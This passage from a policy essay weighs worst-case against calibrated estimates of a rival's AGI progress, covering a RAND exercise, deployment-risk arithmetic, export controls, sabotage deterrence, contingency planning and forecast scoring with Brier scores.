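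In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the temptation to accept a high risk of losing control of AI with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If several powers took the gamble, they write, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". Some people would still take it because they think rule by a hostile power would be as bad as extinction. Unlike extinction, though, foreign domination can sometimes be reversed, as it was in Eastern Europe after 1989. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. That would make the two dangers more comparable, but it would give no reason to ignore either.

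A RAND exercise shows how much the choice depends on this judgment. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which participants advised a fictional US president. They first heard that China's Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. All participants heard the same intelligence, but those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The exercise was fictional and had no control group, but it suggests that a better estimate of China's program wouldn't have settled the argument. Participants also wanted the government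 to be able to check the technical claims, including the 12-month timeline.

### What if the rival's AI is misaligned too?

Advocates of racing reasonably reply that if China is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, American restraint won't prevent a disaster, and it may be better for the more careful country to go first.

The case for deploying early holds only if going first stops the rival. Suppose the rival will deploy a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe unless it is stopped. The government's system carries a 10% risk if deployed now or 2% if deployed after a year, and the two systems' risks are independent.

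| Choice | Risk of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, and this stops the rival | 10% |
| Deploy now, and the rival deploys anyway | 28% |
| Wait a year while the rival deploys | About 22% |

If the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, deploying now is better when it has more than about a 36% chance of stopping the rival. A system that is only a few months ahead probably wouldn't stop a nuclear-armed state from deploying its own. A system that could stop that state would be the kind that is most dangerous to lose control of.

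The reply also rests on the assumption that the rival's risk is fixed. A Chinese developer that sees an American one hurrying may cut its own testing, so racing can increase the danger used to justify it. And if each government believes it is the careful one, both will try to deploy first.

A planner who believes the rival's system may be misaligned has a reason to help make it safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Alignment methods might spread in the same way, though some could also make a rival's models more useful.

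### Responses that don't require early deployment

A government can act on a frightening estimate without deploying anything early. Jim Mitre warns in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) against focusing on only one danger, because a crash program might provoke China into racing and a moratorium might let China get ahead. The options below differ in how much a government would lose if the estimate proves wrong and in how much they would alarm a rival.

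| Response | Benefit if the rival is close | Result if it is far behind | What the rival may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights (the trained parameters) | It can't catch up by stealing them | Still keeps out criminals and other spies | Mostly defensive, though it will know less about the models |
| Protecting power grids and computer networks | An attack does less damage | Still helps against criminals and accidents | Defensive, unless it looks like preparation for a war |
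| Chip export controls | Its next models take longer | Lost sales, and more Chinese investment in chips | The aim is containment |
| Contingency plans | Officials lose less time in a crisis | Little waste | Little, unless plans for an attack leak |
| Threats to sabotage its projects | It may hold back | Needless risk of conflict | Hostile intent |

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy based on protection and resilience rather than on winning the race or limiting its speed. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare it with changes in the nuclear standoff. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s, their weapons were much more likely to survive one, so leaders could wait in a crisis. Similarly, a country that expects to withstand a rival's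 AI-assisted attack has less need to match every new model at once. Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that could overcome any defense, but it is useful until such a system exists.

Export controls have a larger effect on the lead, and a clearer drawback. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and roughly twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. On those figures, chip policy matters far more to the race than safety rules do. But Beijing is likely to see the controls as an attempt to hold it back, and they have already pushed it toward self-reliance.

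Sabotage is the riskiest response. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power expects its rivals to disable any project that could let it dominate them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says this requires the United States to warn that a destabilizing project would provoke retaliation, and to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival programs. The threat could discourage a reckless race to superintelligence. But if each side acts on its worst-case estimate, one of them may attack a project that was years from success.

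Contingency plans take comparatively few resources, but RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* stresses that they must exist before the crisis. A government could decide now who would check a claim that a rival had reached AGI, how quickly, and what officials would do while they waited. Without such a plan, officials under pressure may find it easiest to deploy whatever is ready.

### Estimates that resist both errors

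An analyst can make worst-case planning safer by reporting the range of possibilities and leaving the caution to the planner. She might say there is a 10% chance the rival gets there within six months, an even chance within 21 months, and a 90% chance within three years, instead of saying only "as little as six months". The planner can then prepare for the six-month case without mistaking it for the likely one or adding caution to a number that already includes some.

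Stating assumptions explicitly also helps. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that confident policies rest on hidden assumptions about how AI will develop, and asks planners to consider eight possible worlds. Three yes-or-no questions produce the eight. A planner might ask whether AI will soon surpass people, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether Beijing is racing. A policy that does well in only one of these worlds is a bet that its assumptions are right. Planners can also imagine that things have gone wrong and explain why. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does this for the arrival of AGI, considering different scenarios that could have led to a bad outcome. The exercise makes planners less likely to prepare for only one danger.

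Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who warned against mirror-imaging, also developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them, looking mainly for evidence that counts against an explanation. A Chinese executive's speech about superintelligence fits a secret state program, but it fits a company trying to attract investors just as well, so it shouldn't change the estimated probability that the program exists. An order pooling companies' chips might be three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. That would raise an initial estimate of 10% to 25%, which is a serious warning but far from proof.

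Outside critics can catch errors that colleagues share, but they can also add to the alarm. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, Team B, reexamine its evidence about the Soviet Union. Most of the panel already took a dark view of Soviet aims. They found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. No evidence could have refuted that reasoning. A government does better to invite critics who disagree with each other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), for example, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unchecked competition invites disaster.

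Agencies also need to keep score. A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an analyst is asked each quarter whether a Chinese model will match the best American one on a given test, and this happens 20% of the time. If she always says 70% to be safe, her average score is about 0.41. If she says 20%, it is 0.16. An analyst who knows that her superiors will check her record has a reason to resist shading her forecasts upward, even if missing a threat would bring her more blame than a false alarm.

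Ranges can also be scored. If an agency gives 20 ranges and says it is 80% confident in each, about 16 should contain the right answer. If only 10 do, its ranges are too narrow. If the rival was also slower than forecast in nearly all the misses, the agency is too alarmed. Scoring works well for questions about capability, because the agency can check its forecasts every few months as new models are released, but badly for questions about intentions, where the truth may take decades to emerge. It also can't show whether a 2% estimate of catastrophe was right.
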